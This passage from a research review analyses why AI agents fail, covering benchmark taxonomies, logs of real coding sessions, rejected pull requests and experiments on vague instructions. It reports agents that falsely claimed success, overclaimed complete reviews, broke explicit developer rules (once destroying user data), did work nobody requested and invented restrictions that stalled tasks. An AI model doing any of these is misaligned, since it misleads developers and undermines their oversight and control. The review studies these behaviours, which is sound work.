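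The list has no category for vague requests or lost context. Experts and engineers checked that each task's description gave enough information before admitting the task, so vague requests should be uncommon, but lost context may not be. The breakdown also leaves out runs that ended for lack of time or computing resources. Across all the systems tested, 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit.

### Do the leading causes change as models improve?

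Answering this requires running several models on the same tasks and labelling their failures in the same way. Comparing GPT-4o on shop tasks with Opus 4.7 on radiology department tasks can't settle it, because the model, the task and the categories all differ.

*TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, comes closer to such a design. It covers around 10,000 traces from seven models, ranging from Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters to GPT-5.4 Mini, on four benchmarks, including a successor to τ-bench. Its taxonomy divides failures into those of planning and acting, monitoring progress, and judging the outcome, and links each type to a skill such as keeping track of the current state or following policy. Some patterns recur across benchmarks and model families. Because all three groups describe abilities of the agent, the taxonomy is better suited to finding out which skills a model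 lacks than to weighing the agent's errors against faults in its surroundings.

The best evidence on current models comes from *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Six systems acted as personal assistants in 60-day simulated lives, where they had to notice problems, such as a premium wrongly listed as unpaid, and resolve them before a deadline. A language model proposed one main problem for each failure, and human reviewers checked every proposal against the trace. The reviewers set aside 160 failures that normal limits, such as quotas or permissions, fully explained, and classified the remaining 1,936.

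| System | Information gap | Action not taken or not adjusted | Self-imposed restriction | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 46.9% | 10.4% | 2.4% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek | 18.6% | 16.2% | 20.6% | 29.1% |
| Fable | 46.3% | 10.1% | 23.4% | 15.0% |
| Qwen | 24.9% | 12.9% | 29.8% | 18.8% |
| Gemini | 35.2% | 23.4% | 9.3% | 23.1% |
| Grok | 13.7% | 47.7% | 22.3% | 11.8% |
| All | 30.2% | 21.3% | 18.9% | 21.3% |

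The systems are listed from most to least successful, from Astra, which met 61.6% of targets, to Grok, which met 23.6%. An information gap means the assistant never found the facts it needed, or found them but did not combine or retain them. A self-imposed restriction is a rule the assistant made up, such as waiting for a document that nobody had asked for.

No cause becomes steadily more or less common as success rates rise. Fable and Qwen succeeded about equally often, at 36.1% and 35.8%, but Fable's main problem was missing information and Qwen's was invented restrictions. A single leading cause for all agents would not describe Grok or Qwen. The comparison is weaker for Astra, which ran in a different harness from the other five, and for more than a third of its failures the trace did not establish any specific problem.

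Other studies find that the most common type of failure shifts at the lower end of the capability range. *WorldBench* (2026), a multilingual test, assigns each failed run one of five outcomes. When the smallest models failed, they most often ran out of permitted steps (up to 43% of failures for EuroLLM-9B), while the stronger models most often finished with a wrong output. These outcomes are symptoms, so they show that better models finish more often but not why their answers are wrong. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) compared two generations of Gemini on the same security tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed before it could observe the state of the target system. Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but often failed later.

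The most common kinds of failure vary less among strong models. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined failed runs from three frontier models on 45 benchmarks. Two people labelled 200 runs, and a Gemini judge extended the labels to 6,028, with moderate agreement with the human labels (a kappa of 0.51). Wrong factual answers, faulty algorithms and code changes that broke hidden tests were the most common problems for all three models, whichever harness they used. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited eight combinations of model and harness on research tasks, and the same four failure patterns were among the ten most frequent for every combination. Engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the 12,712 patterns found. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), faults of action and planning make up 69% of 6,967 mistakes. These last two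 papers count every occurrence of a problem, so neither percentage is a share of failed runs.

Better models thus seem to avoid crude failures, such as malformed actions and endless loops, and fail instead on judgement, knowledge and follow-through. In most of these studies, the largest causes are the agent's own errors. This is partly because benchmark designers remove many vague instructions and broken tools before testing, since requests must be precise enough to grade and environments stable enough to rerun. In τ-bench, where a simulated customer could leave out information, underspecified requests caused a third of the failures.

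## What goes wrong in real coding sessions?

Developers at work rarely write requests precise enough to grade an agent's work against. They often start with a rough idea, look at what the agent produces, and add to the request or change it. To find out what goes wrong under these conditions, Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 software projects.

The sessions come from two sources. Of these, 14,789 are chats with coding agents, dated September 2024 to April 2026, that a tool called SpecStory saved as text files and developers published along with their code. The other 5,785, dated January to April 2026, come from an early version of the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). The developers in that dataset chose to have a logging tool record their sessions publicly. Both sources therefore overrepresent early adopters and public projects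 and underrepresent companies' internal work.

About 12,200 of the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent. In the rest, developers used an agent such as Claude Code from the command line, where they tend to hand over broader tasks.

### Finding failures through objections

Tang and colleagues define an episode as a breakdown that drew a correction or an objection. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only alongside an instruction from several messages earlier. For each episode, it wrote a description and copied the messages that supported that description.

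This produced 29,896 episodes, many of them spurious. The researchers read 100 and found two common mistakes. The model had flagged behaviour that no developer had complained about, or it had concluded that the agent never did something because the log didn't show it, although many logs leave out edits and commands. They therefore ran GPT-5.4 again, telling it to reject any episode whose quotations did not support its description, which left 16,118 episodes (54%).

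Two experts read 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% genuine. They also read 30 whole sessions and rated how completely the method had captured their episodes, giving an average score of 1.77 out of 2. When the model filtered a test set without the list of reasons for rejection, it kept 74% of the set instead of 56%, but 27 of 30 newly accepted episodes were false.

GPT-5.4 then labeled every episode with one or more symptoms and one or two causes, using a codebook that two researchers had developed over three rounds. On a sample of 100 episodes, its symptom labels matched the final human labels 84% of the time and its cause labels 72% of the time. The two researchers had agreed with each other on 79% of symptoms and 65% of causes before discussing their differences. None of these percentages is corrected for chance agreement. The cause labels are less reliable than the symptom labels,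 especially for rare causes. If more than a quarter of the cause labels are wrong, a cause with a 4% share could be much more or less common than that.

### What developers objected to

| Symptom | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
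| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreach | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Operational error | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |
| Other | 0.34% | 0.45% | 0.12% |

In a constraint violation, the agent breaks a rule that the developer stated explicitly. Many of these rules concern how to work, such as marking a task as done only after the developer approves it. Some agents broke them again after several reminders. Violations can also do damage. In one session, an agent helping with a login feature repeatedly changed a cloud service's configuration in ways that replaced the store of user accounts. The developer reported that this had destroyed user data and that the next planned change would have deleted the store again.

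Inaccurate self-reporting means the agent gives a false account of its own work, usually by claiming success too early. One developer asked an agent to verify every part of a task. The agent reported that all ten parts were complete and the feature worked. The developer tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column.

Overreach means doing work that nobody requested. For example, a developer asked why one slide was in landscape, and the agent changed the slides' format, although the developer wanted landscape throughout. In an operational error, the agent's plan is sound but its action is malformed. For example, one agent joined two commands with a symbol that the developer's version of PowerShell did not accept.

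The shares add up to about 131% because an episode can have several symptoms. Of the 16,118 episodes, 11,267 have one symptom, 4,764 have two, and 87 have three or more. In 27.56% of the episodes with a false report, the agent had also violated a constraint, and it typically reported that it had met the developer's condition when it had not.

### What the judge named as the cause

| Cause | All episodes | Editor | Command line |
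|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following failure | 36.49% | 29.96% | 48.50% |
| Cannot determine | 26.85% | 28.97% | 22.94% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% | 17.65% | 11.15% |
| Premature action | 11.11% | 11.94% | 9.58% |
| Doing more than requested | 9.47% | 10.65% | 7.29% |
| Context loss | 4.30% | 4.37% | 4.18% |
| Default habit overrode a stated preference | 2.44% | 2.63% | 2.10% |

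These shares add up to 106%, because 969 episodes have two causes.

The most common cause, "instruction-following failure", explains little. The judge was to choose it when an agent had received a clear instruction and did not follow it, and nothing in the conversation indicated why. This label accounts for 73.68% of constraint violations, where it largely restates the symptom. Another 26.85% of episodes have no identified cause. In 63% of episodes, then, the judge could identify what the agent did wrong but found no specific explanation in the log. The agent may have broken some rules because it forgot them, which would make context loss more common than 4.30%.

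The other labels are more informative. The most common cause of wrong diagnoses is premature action (41.01%), meaning that the agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project. The judge attributed 44.10% of the episodes in which the agent misread the developer's intent to underspecified instructions. This supports the common view that vague requests lead to misreadings, but more than half of the misreadings were not attributed to vagueness. Logs can't show whether a clearer request would have prevented the problem, and testing that requires a controlled experiment.

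The list has no cause for a changed or broken environment. If a service outage ruined a session, the judge could only blame the agent or the developer's instruction, or choose "cannot determine". The 2.87% for operational errors doesn't measure such failures, because that label covers mistakes in the agent's own commands. The list also has no cause for poor coordination, and the researchers merged the output of helper agents into the main agent's messages before the analysis. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often either problem makes coding agents fail.

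In most episodes (90.50%), the developer lost only time and trust. In 8.44%, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking the build, and in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. Only 1,504 episodes had a solution visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, and in 2.99% it corrected itself without an objection.

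### Editors, command lines and the trend to 2026

Constraint violations are less frequent in command-line sessions than in editor sessions, even though they make up a larger share of episodes. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 episodes per developer message in editors and 0.051 on the command line. Multiplying these rates by the shares in the table gives roughly 4 constraint violations per 100 messages in editors and 2.5 on the command line. The gap is even bigger for other kinds of trouble, especially faulty code, which makes up a much smaller share of episodes on the command line.

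The two groups also differ in which agents developers used and what they asked for, so the contrast does not isolate the effect of the interface. Differences between the two data sources don't fully explain it either, because it also appears within the SpecStory sessions, where constraint violations make up 44.75% of episodes on the command line and 32.26% in editors.

Damage by command-line agents extended beyond the code they were working on more often than damage by agents in editors. Among damaging command-line episodes, 31.03% affected the wider project, for example through a commit to the wrong branch, and 7.82% affected outside systems, compared with 12.70% and 1.60% in editors.

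From February 2025 to April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Wrong diagnoses, overreach and faulty implementations made up a shrinking share of the episodes, while constraint violations and false reports made up a growing one. Because the total fell, these growing shares don't imply that agents broke more rules or misreported more often per message. The rise in the share of constraint violations was statistically significant in both editor and command-line sessions, but the rise for false reports was not significant in either group. Part of the overall increase in the share of false reports may reflect the growing proportion of command-line sessions, where false reports make up a larger share of episodes.

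Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and finished tasks, which are easy to check, more than it rewards following a developer's rules or reporting honestly. This explanation would fit the trend, but they did not test it.

### What developers fix without comment

Tang and colleagues counted only developers' objections, so they probably underestimated the share of faulty implementations relative to that of constraint violations. Developers tend to complain when an agent ignores a rule, but they may correct a small coding error themselves.

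SWE-chat makes some of these silent repairs visible, because its logging tool links each session to the code the developer eventually saved to the project (the commit). By September 2026 the dataset held almost 18,000 sessions, more than three times as many as the version Tang and colleagues used. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit an agent had made, marked each line it wrote, and checked which lines appeared in the commit. Only 59.4% did. Developers deleted 29.8%, and the agent or the developer overwrote the rest. The researchers examined 100 of the deletions by hand, and in 92 the code did not reappear in any form.

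Developers may delete lines that aren't faulty because they changed the plan or wanted less code. The true share of surviving code is probably lower than the measured one, since developers who abandon a session's output altogether may never publish its log. The measure shows that developers reject much more of the agents' work than their objections alone would suggest, but it doesn't show why.

In the SWE-chat study, Baumann and colleagues also counted objections, but defined them much more broadly. In sessions with Claude Code, developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back after it had finished in 45.7%, a total of 50.2%. Baumann and colleagues count a message as pushback even if the developer has merely changed the requirements, and they told their judge to lean towards pushback when a message contained words such as "undo" or "you missed". The judge agreed with human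 labels on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 cases. Tang and colleagues found only 0.051 episodes per message on the command line, but they required quoted evidence that the agent had departed from what the developer wanted, and could combine several objections into one episode. The 50.2% is best read as a measure of how much steering agents need, and the number of actual failures is lower.

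The agents seldom asked for guidance themselves. Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in about 3% of turns.

### Errors that nobody noticed

False reports rarely ruin a task themselves, but they make errors harder to see, and developers can't object to errors they haven't seen. In the jacket example, an honest final message would not have changed which jacket the agent ordered, but the customer could have intervened before the order shipped.

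In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined how common false reports are when nobody complains. They chose one report from each session in a random sample of SWE-chat sessions and compared the claims in 435 reports with the record of what the agent had done. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported. One researcher labelled the reports and another checked the labels, so this figure has no independent measure of agreement.

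Yang and colleagues also studied 339 false claims that agents had admitted to after a challenge, taken from the episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had accomplished. The rest misdescribed a result, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave an unfounded technical explanation. Many of the claims described real work. In one case, an agent merged two sets of changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository. Developers needed a median of three further messages to sort out a false claim, and nine or more in a tenth of cases.

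The errors in these reports range in seriousness from a miscounted list to a fix that never reached users. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 analysis by the research organisation Transluce, applied a much stricter standard. It counted a session only if the agent had oversold its success flagrantly, such as by inventing test results, or with serious consequences, such as by putting untested code into production. Only 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions met this standard. That figure is compatible with the 37.24%, since most unsupported claims are neither flagrant nor serious in their consequences. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 22.58% in the symptom table, which is a share of the episodes that developers objected to.

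False reporting also occurs in controlled tests, where researchers know exactly what the agent did. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that required reviewing a set of files. All the files fitted into each model's context window, so lack of space can't explain why agents skipped some. The researchers counted a file as seen if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still left at least one file unseen in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

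Of these incomplete reviews, 52.8% claimed to be complete, and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. The combined rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had looked at every file. A developer who relied on such a report would have had no reason to object, and the session would have appeared successful under Tang and colleagues' method.

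Some errors remain after the code is in use. Baumann and colleagues used a program to check each commit for security weaknesses. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where agents had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. A third of the findings concerned one fairly specific rule about automated build scripts, but the rest covered a broad range, including weaknesses that could let an attacker run commands or tamper with database queries. Developers had either missed these problems or accepted them when they committed the code.

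No study has yet established what share of coding agents' errors goes unnoticed. The nearest estimate comes from ordinary ChatGPT conversations in 2023 and 2024. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used a language model to label 100,000 of them and found that users gave no sign of a problem in 79% of those that failed. But 63% of all the conversations were a single question and answer, so the user sent no later message that could have contained a complaint. Among longer conversations that failed, the share was 50%. The share may be lower in coding sessions, because developers can run the code and see it fail, or higher, because they may accept large amounts of code without reading it.

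### Why projects reject agents' code

Rejected pull requests provide evidence that does not depend on what a developer said to the agent. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the project's maintainers review and either merge or close. Two research teams examined pull requests by five coding agents, including OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Both teams used the same public collection from 2025, so their findings are not independent.

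In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that projects had merged 71.48% of 33,596 pull requests. They sampled 600 rejected ones and identified the main reason for rejection in each of the 562 that were still accessible. The most common reason was that nobody had seriously reviewed the proposal (228). In 142 cases another pull request already contained the same work, and in 99 the change failed the project's automated build or tests. Only 34 were rejected mainly because the implementation was incorrect or incomplete.

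Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied only the 8,106 proposals to fix bugs. Projects merged 65.0% of these. Two of the researchers independently labelled 326 that maintainers had closed without merging, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.82.

| Main reason for closing a bug fix | Share of 326 |
|---|---|
| Another pull request solved the problem | 22.1% |
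| Failing tests | 18.1% |
| Incorrect or incomplete fix | 15.3% |
| Inactivity | 9.2% |
| Issue obsolete or low priority | 8.0% |
| Deployment or build failure | 5.2% |
| All other reasons | 22.1% |

Technical problems (failing tests, wrong fixes, and build or deployment failures) account for 39% of these closures, compared with 22% of the rejections that Ehsani and colleagues sampled. The difference is probably partly because bug fixes are harder to get right than many other changes, such as edits to documentation, and partly because the two teams sampled differently. Ehsani and colleagues balanced their sample across the five agents, which affects the totals because the agents' proposals fail for different reasons. In the sample of bug fixes, 55% of Codex's closed proposals had failed tests, while 54% of those by Devin, another coding agent, were closed for inactivity.

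Many of the rejected proposals may have contained good code. If a maintainer never looks at a fix, or has already merged another one, its rejection is little evidence about the quality of the agent's work. The rejection rate is therefore a poor measure of how often agents fail, though it measures how much of their work goes unused.

The most common symptom in the conversations, breaking the developer's rules, is almost absent from these records. Ehsani and colleagues found only 9 pull requests whose main problem was that the agent had ignored or misunderstood a reviewer's instructions. Nobody reviewed 228 of the pull requests, so those had no reviewer instructions to ignore. In other cases, the developer working with the agent may have caught the broken rule before submitting the code, or another problem may have been recorded as the main one, since each pull request could have only one.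 Most of the rules in the sessions also concern how the agent does the work, whereas pull requests record whether the project wanted the finished change.

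## Do agents fail because instructions are vague?

Annotators attributed a third of τ-bench failures to underspecified requests, and a language model attributed 15.36% of breakdowns in real coding sessions to the same cause. Both figures are judgments made from finished traces. To test whether missing information makes agents fail, researchers take tasks that agents can solve, remove part of the request and run the agents again. The results depend heavily on whether the agent could have found the missing information elsewhere, which most failure labels don't record.

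### One request, four explanations

*SWE-Interact* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a failed run on the code of Open Library, an online book catalogue. A simulated user asked a coding agent for a function that checks whether the web address of a book cover belongs to an allowed site. The user specified two inputs, the address and the list of allowed sites. But the benchmark's tests also called the function with only the address, in which case it was supposed to use a built-in list. All the remaining test failures were errors reporting that the second input was missing.

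Who is to blame depends on where the agent could have learned about the built-in list. If it appeared only in the tests, the agent could not have passed except by luck. If the user knew about the list and would have said so, the agent could have asked. If other code in the project already called the function with one input, the agent could have found out by searching the files. If the user had mentioned the list in an earlier message but the agent took it for an optional extra, the request was complete and the agent misread it.

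Labelling schemes often merge these cases. Raghavendra and colleagues labelled this run "missing user requirement", and they regard such failures as probable faults in the benchmark. An annotator using Tang and colleagues' codebook could choose "underspecified instruction", which attributes the failure to the user's request. Barke and colleagues have a similar category that also partly blames the agent for not asking. All three labels are defensible here, though they differ on what needs fixing.

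### Requirements revealed one at a time

SWE-Interact contains 75 coding tasks, 25 from each of three existing benchmarks. In the original tasks, the agent receives every requirement at the start. In the interactive version, a language model plays a developer who opens with a short, vague request and adds requirements while reviewing the agent's work. Raghavendra and colleagues modelled this developer on a common type of SWE-chat user, who writes briefly, criticizes details and leaves all the coding to the agent. The simulated developer can inspect the agent's files, and the agent can ask it questions. The final code is checked for correctness using the original tests and grading criteria.

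| Model | All requirements at the start | Requirements revealed gradually | Steps, compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 3.2 times |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 3.9 times |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 1.7 times |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.7% | 3.3 times |

The two strongest models succeeded about half as often on the interactive tasks as on the original ones. Sonnet 4.6's drop is too small to distinguish from chance, because each model attempted the original tasks only once and the interactive ones only twice.

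The vague opening request doesn't explain the whole drop. In one task, the developer asked in a few lines for imported author records to be matched to existing ones by external identifiers. GPT 5.5 explored the code and then wrote a plan that scored 96 out of 100 on a checklist of the task's full requirements, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 19 with the same message. By the end of their runs, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 had addressed over 90% of the requirements on average, but most of their solutions failed.

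GPT 5.5 then labelled 287 failed runs, giving each any of five labels that applied.

| Label | Meaning | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Technical implementation bug | The agent understood the requirement but wrote faulty code | about a third |
| Forgotten requirement | The agent never implemented something from an earlier message | about a third |
| Misinterpretation or bad assumption | The agent misunderstood, or assumed something instead of asking | about 14% |
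| Missing user requirement | No message from the user contained the requirement | about 12% |
| Regression | A new requirement led the agent to break code that had worked | the remainder |

So even in a benchmark built around incomplete requests, about two thirds of the labels concern requirements that the agent had received.

The definition of "missing user requirement" depends only on what the user wrote, not on whether the agent could have asked. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the developer's first correction, before hearing the rest. A requirement missed this way fits the label, even though the agent would have learned of it by continuing the conversation. In other runs, asking might not have helped, because the simulated developer is instructed to answer only one of several unrelated questions at a time and not to volunteer details early on. The 12% may therefore include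 both runs where the agent stopped too soon and runs where the benchmark was at fault. The label for bad assumptions has a similar problem, because it covers both misreading a clear request and failing to ask about an unclear one.

### Removing information and allowing questions

Other experiments compare how agents do with the full request, a request with gaps, and a request with gaps plus someone who can answer questions. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to shorten the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. A second model, which had the full text, played the user and answered questions. Every coding model solved significantly more issues when it had to ask questions than when it worked from the shortened text alone. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on the full issues, and Llama 3.1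 70B reached 54%. The comparison is imperfect because the simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing.

Models rarely asked questions unless prompted to. When the instructions only allowed questions, Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened issues. That share fell to 18% when the instructions said that questions were critical to success. Qwen 3 Coder never asked any, however strongly the instructions encouraged it.

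*LHAW*, by Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), deletes one or two pieces of information from tasks in existing benchmarks. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), gives each task three to five gaps or contradictions that the agent can resolve only by asking. Both papers count a task as solved if at least one of three runs succeeds.

| Test | Model | Full information | Gaps, no questions | Gaps, questions allowed | How often the model asked |
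|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHAW, general tool use | Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | in 73% of runs |
| LHAW, general tool use | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | in 97% of runs |
| LHAW, code repair | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | in 81% of runs |
| LHAW, code repair | Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | in 11% of runs |
| HiL-Bench, database queries | Opus 4.6 | 91% | 5% or less | 39% | about 61% of gaps |
| HiL-Bench, database queries | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 5% or less | 17% | about 23% of gaps |
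| HiL-Bench, code repair | Opus 4.6 | 69% | 5% or less | 9% | about 35% of gaps |

These comparisons show that missing information does cause failures, but we can infer little about ordinary use from the size of the drop. Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that their reference models could solve more than 5% of the time without asking. Pu and colleagues started from tasks that their reference models could solve. In the tool-use test, they chose half of the gaps because agents had always failed without the missing information. They also kept some "benign" gaps, where agents reliably inferred what was missing.

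The original finding of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, that no leading model asks for help at the right times, is out of date. By December 2026, its leaderboard showed Meta's Muse Wonder solving 80% of the tasks with questions allowed and Claude Fable 5.2 solving 77%. Opus 4.6 solved 38%, up from 24% in the original results, so the old and new figures aren't fully comparable, but the best models on the current list still solve about twice as many tasks as it does. The test instructs models to ask an available, knowledgeable person when they can't resolve something themselves.

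Instructions to ask questions can matter a great deal. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, May 2026), a follow-up study, tested commercial coding products on HiL-Bench tasks. OpenAI's Codex solved 7% of them with default settings and 53% after the researchers added a dedicated question tool and instructions that it must ask. Similar changes raised Claude Code only from 3% to 15%. When an agent fails because it didn't ask, the product's settings may therefore be part of the cause.

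Asking more questions doesn't always help much. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in one condition that the user was waiting to answer questions, and in another that the user was very busy. Over the same number of runs, it asked 266 questions in the first condition, which raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points, and 124 in the second, which raised it by 16.7 points. The 142 additional questions therefore added only 8.9 points.

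The value of clarification also depends on when an agent asks for it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while information about inputs, such as which data to use, remained useful until about halfway. After the midpoint, agents that asked for any kind of clarification did worse than if they had never asked. Annotators may therefore need to check when an agent asked a question, as well as whether it was the right one.

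An agent can also get a good answer from the user and misuse it. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that operate everyday apps, describes agents that followed the user's answer but broke a constraint in the original request. Others asked several questions at once and matched the answers to the wrong questions. The original requests were incomplete, but the agents had the missing information by the time they failed.

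### Unclear goals and unstated rules

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of gap in the instructions for 48 tasks. Five models each ran in four harnesses, three times per condition, for a total of 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it completed the task and respected the intended constraints, such as not opening protected files.

| What the request lacked | Success when ambiguous | Success when missing |
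|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full request) | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 33.7% | 0.0% |

When the constraints were removed from the request, agents still completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with the full request, but every completed run broke a rule that had been removed. The benchmark is arguably to blame for that result, but the risk is real because a user may not think to mention that some files are off limits.

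Agents got no reply to their questions in this experiment, so an agent that sensibly stopped to ask about a missing goal was counted as failing. To estimate how often agents would have succeeded if they had received answers, Huang and colleagues gave each run that contained a question the same agent's success rate with the full request. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because agents hardly ever asked about rules they didn't know existed. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Agents in one harness, NullClaw, asked in 26.6% of runs where the request had gaps, while the averages for the other three harnesses were between 8.5% and 10.7%.

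### When the answer was in the project

Asking the user doesn't help if the user doesn't know the answer either. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces TiGanEval, a benchmark built around this situation. In the paper's running example, an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The request logs show that most timed-out payments had actually gone through and only the confirmation was lost. Doing what the owner asked will charge customers twice, which an agent can avoid by reading the logs first.

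TiGanEval has 64 software and research tasks with five requirements each. The partial instruction for each task states at most two of them, and the agent can infer the others from files, records or experiments. GPT-5.6-Sol solved 64.1% of the tasks with the full specification and 10.9% with the partial instruction. The latter figure rose to 29.7% when it could revise its work up to three times after receiving feedback on what had gone wrong in use. Kimi-K3 solved 75.0%, 21.9% and 59.4% in the same three conditions.

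The researchers read 100 failed runs in which the agent had received the partial instruction. In 72 of them, the agent mishandled the available evidence. In 25 of these, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In 21, it never fixed a problem that its own check had revealed. In another 10, it acted on the owner's mistaken belief even though the records contradicted that belief. An annotator could truthfully call the instruction underspecified in all 72 runs, even though the agent had overlooked or ignored information within its reach.

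The evidence is less certain on how often real projects contain the missing information. Liu and colleagues analysed 100 sessions from SWE-chat and found that 56% of the first instructions lacked something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that developers added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself. If that holds more widely, searching the project would supply about half of the missing requirements, and the agent would have to ask about the rest or wait for the developer to notice.

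### Do benchmarks hide the effect of vague requests?

*RealSWE* (2026) supports the view that benchmarks hide failures caused by vague instructions, because they give agents fully specified tasks. It rewrote benchmark issues to resemble the sparse requests that real users send, and all seven models tested solved fewer of them. The drop varied by type of task, and bug repair appeared especially sensitive to missing detail.

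But benchmark tasks are less complete than their designers intend. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, examined DeepSWE, whose prompts were written from scratch and reviewed. It classed 29 of 113 prompts (25.7%) as underspecified, meaning that they omitted at least one requirement that most of the models with passing runs on that task had skipped. DeepSWE supplies a third of the tasks in SWE-Interact, so even the "complete" versions in SWE-Interact may have gaps. On such benchmarks, some failures that annotators attribute to poor reasoning may come from the prompt.

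Benchmarks that allow only one request can also exaggerate the harm from vague instructions. A developer who forgets a requirement can usually add it after seeing the first version, so an incomplete first instruction often adds a round of work rather than ruining the task. This may partly explain why vague instructions account for a modest share of breakdowns in real coding sessions, even though more than half of the sampled first instructions were incomplete.

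### Gaps that simulated users create

Nearly all these experiments use a language model in place of the user, and that model may forget a detail, contradict its instructions or invent a fact. The agent then fails because it lacks information that a real customer would have given.

Simulated users' error rates vary widely. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), annotators found errors by the simulated user in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline ones. Errors that made success impossible occurred in 12% of retail, 13% of airline and 6% of telecom conversations. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a later test in the same family, found them in only 4 of 194 conversations. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, reports a rate of 23.9% for one pairing of agent and simulated user, but a language model labelled those errors.

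Even if the simulated user rarely makes critical errors, those errors can account for a larger share of failures. Suppose an agent fails in half of its conversations, and the simulated user makes success impossible in 12% of all conversations. Those conversations then make up 24% of the failures. Simulated-user errors may have caused some of the τ-bench failures that Barke and colleagues' annotators attributed to underspecified requests.

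Instructions made vague for an experiment can also differ from naturally vague ones. Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their shortened issues with real issues that annotators had judged too vague. The real ones contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem, so the experiment probably removed more than a typical careless user leaves out. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also note that their simulated user may be more cooperative than a real one, which would make the agent's questions seem more useful than they are.

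In SWE-Interact, Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it was given the full requirements, but far fewer when it worked with a simulated developer. The choice of simulated developer changed the results but did not account for the drop. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the developer, 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did, and 29.3% when Opus 4.7 played a more forthcoming developer.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in such tests. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) provides data to check this for failures that users cause. With real people on τ²-bench tasks, agents succeeded in 61% of conversations, and the researchers attributed 21% of the failures to the user. With GPT 5.4 Mini as the user, agents succeeded in 70%, and 29% of the failures were attributed to the user. These rates work out to about 8 user-caused failures per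 100 conversations with people and 9 with GPT 5.4 Mini. With the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 21. A capable simulated user seems to cause about as many failures as real people do, though perhaps for different reasons, while a weak one adds many that real users would not cause.

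## How often do agents fail because they lose context?

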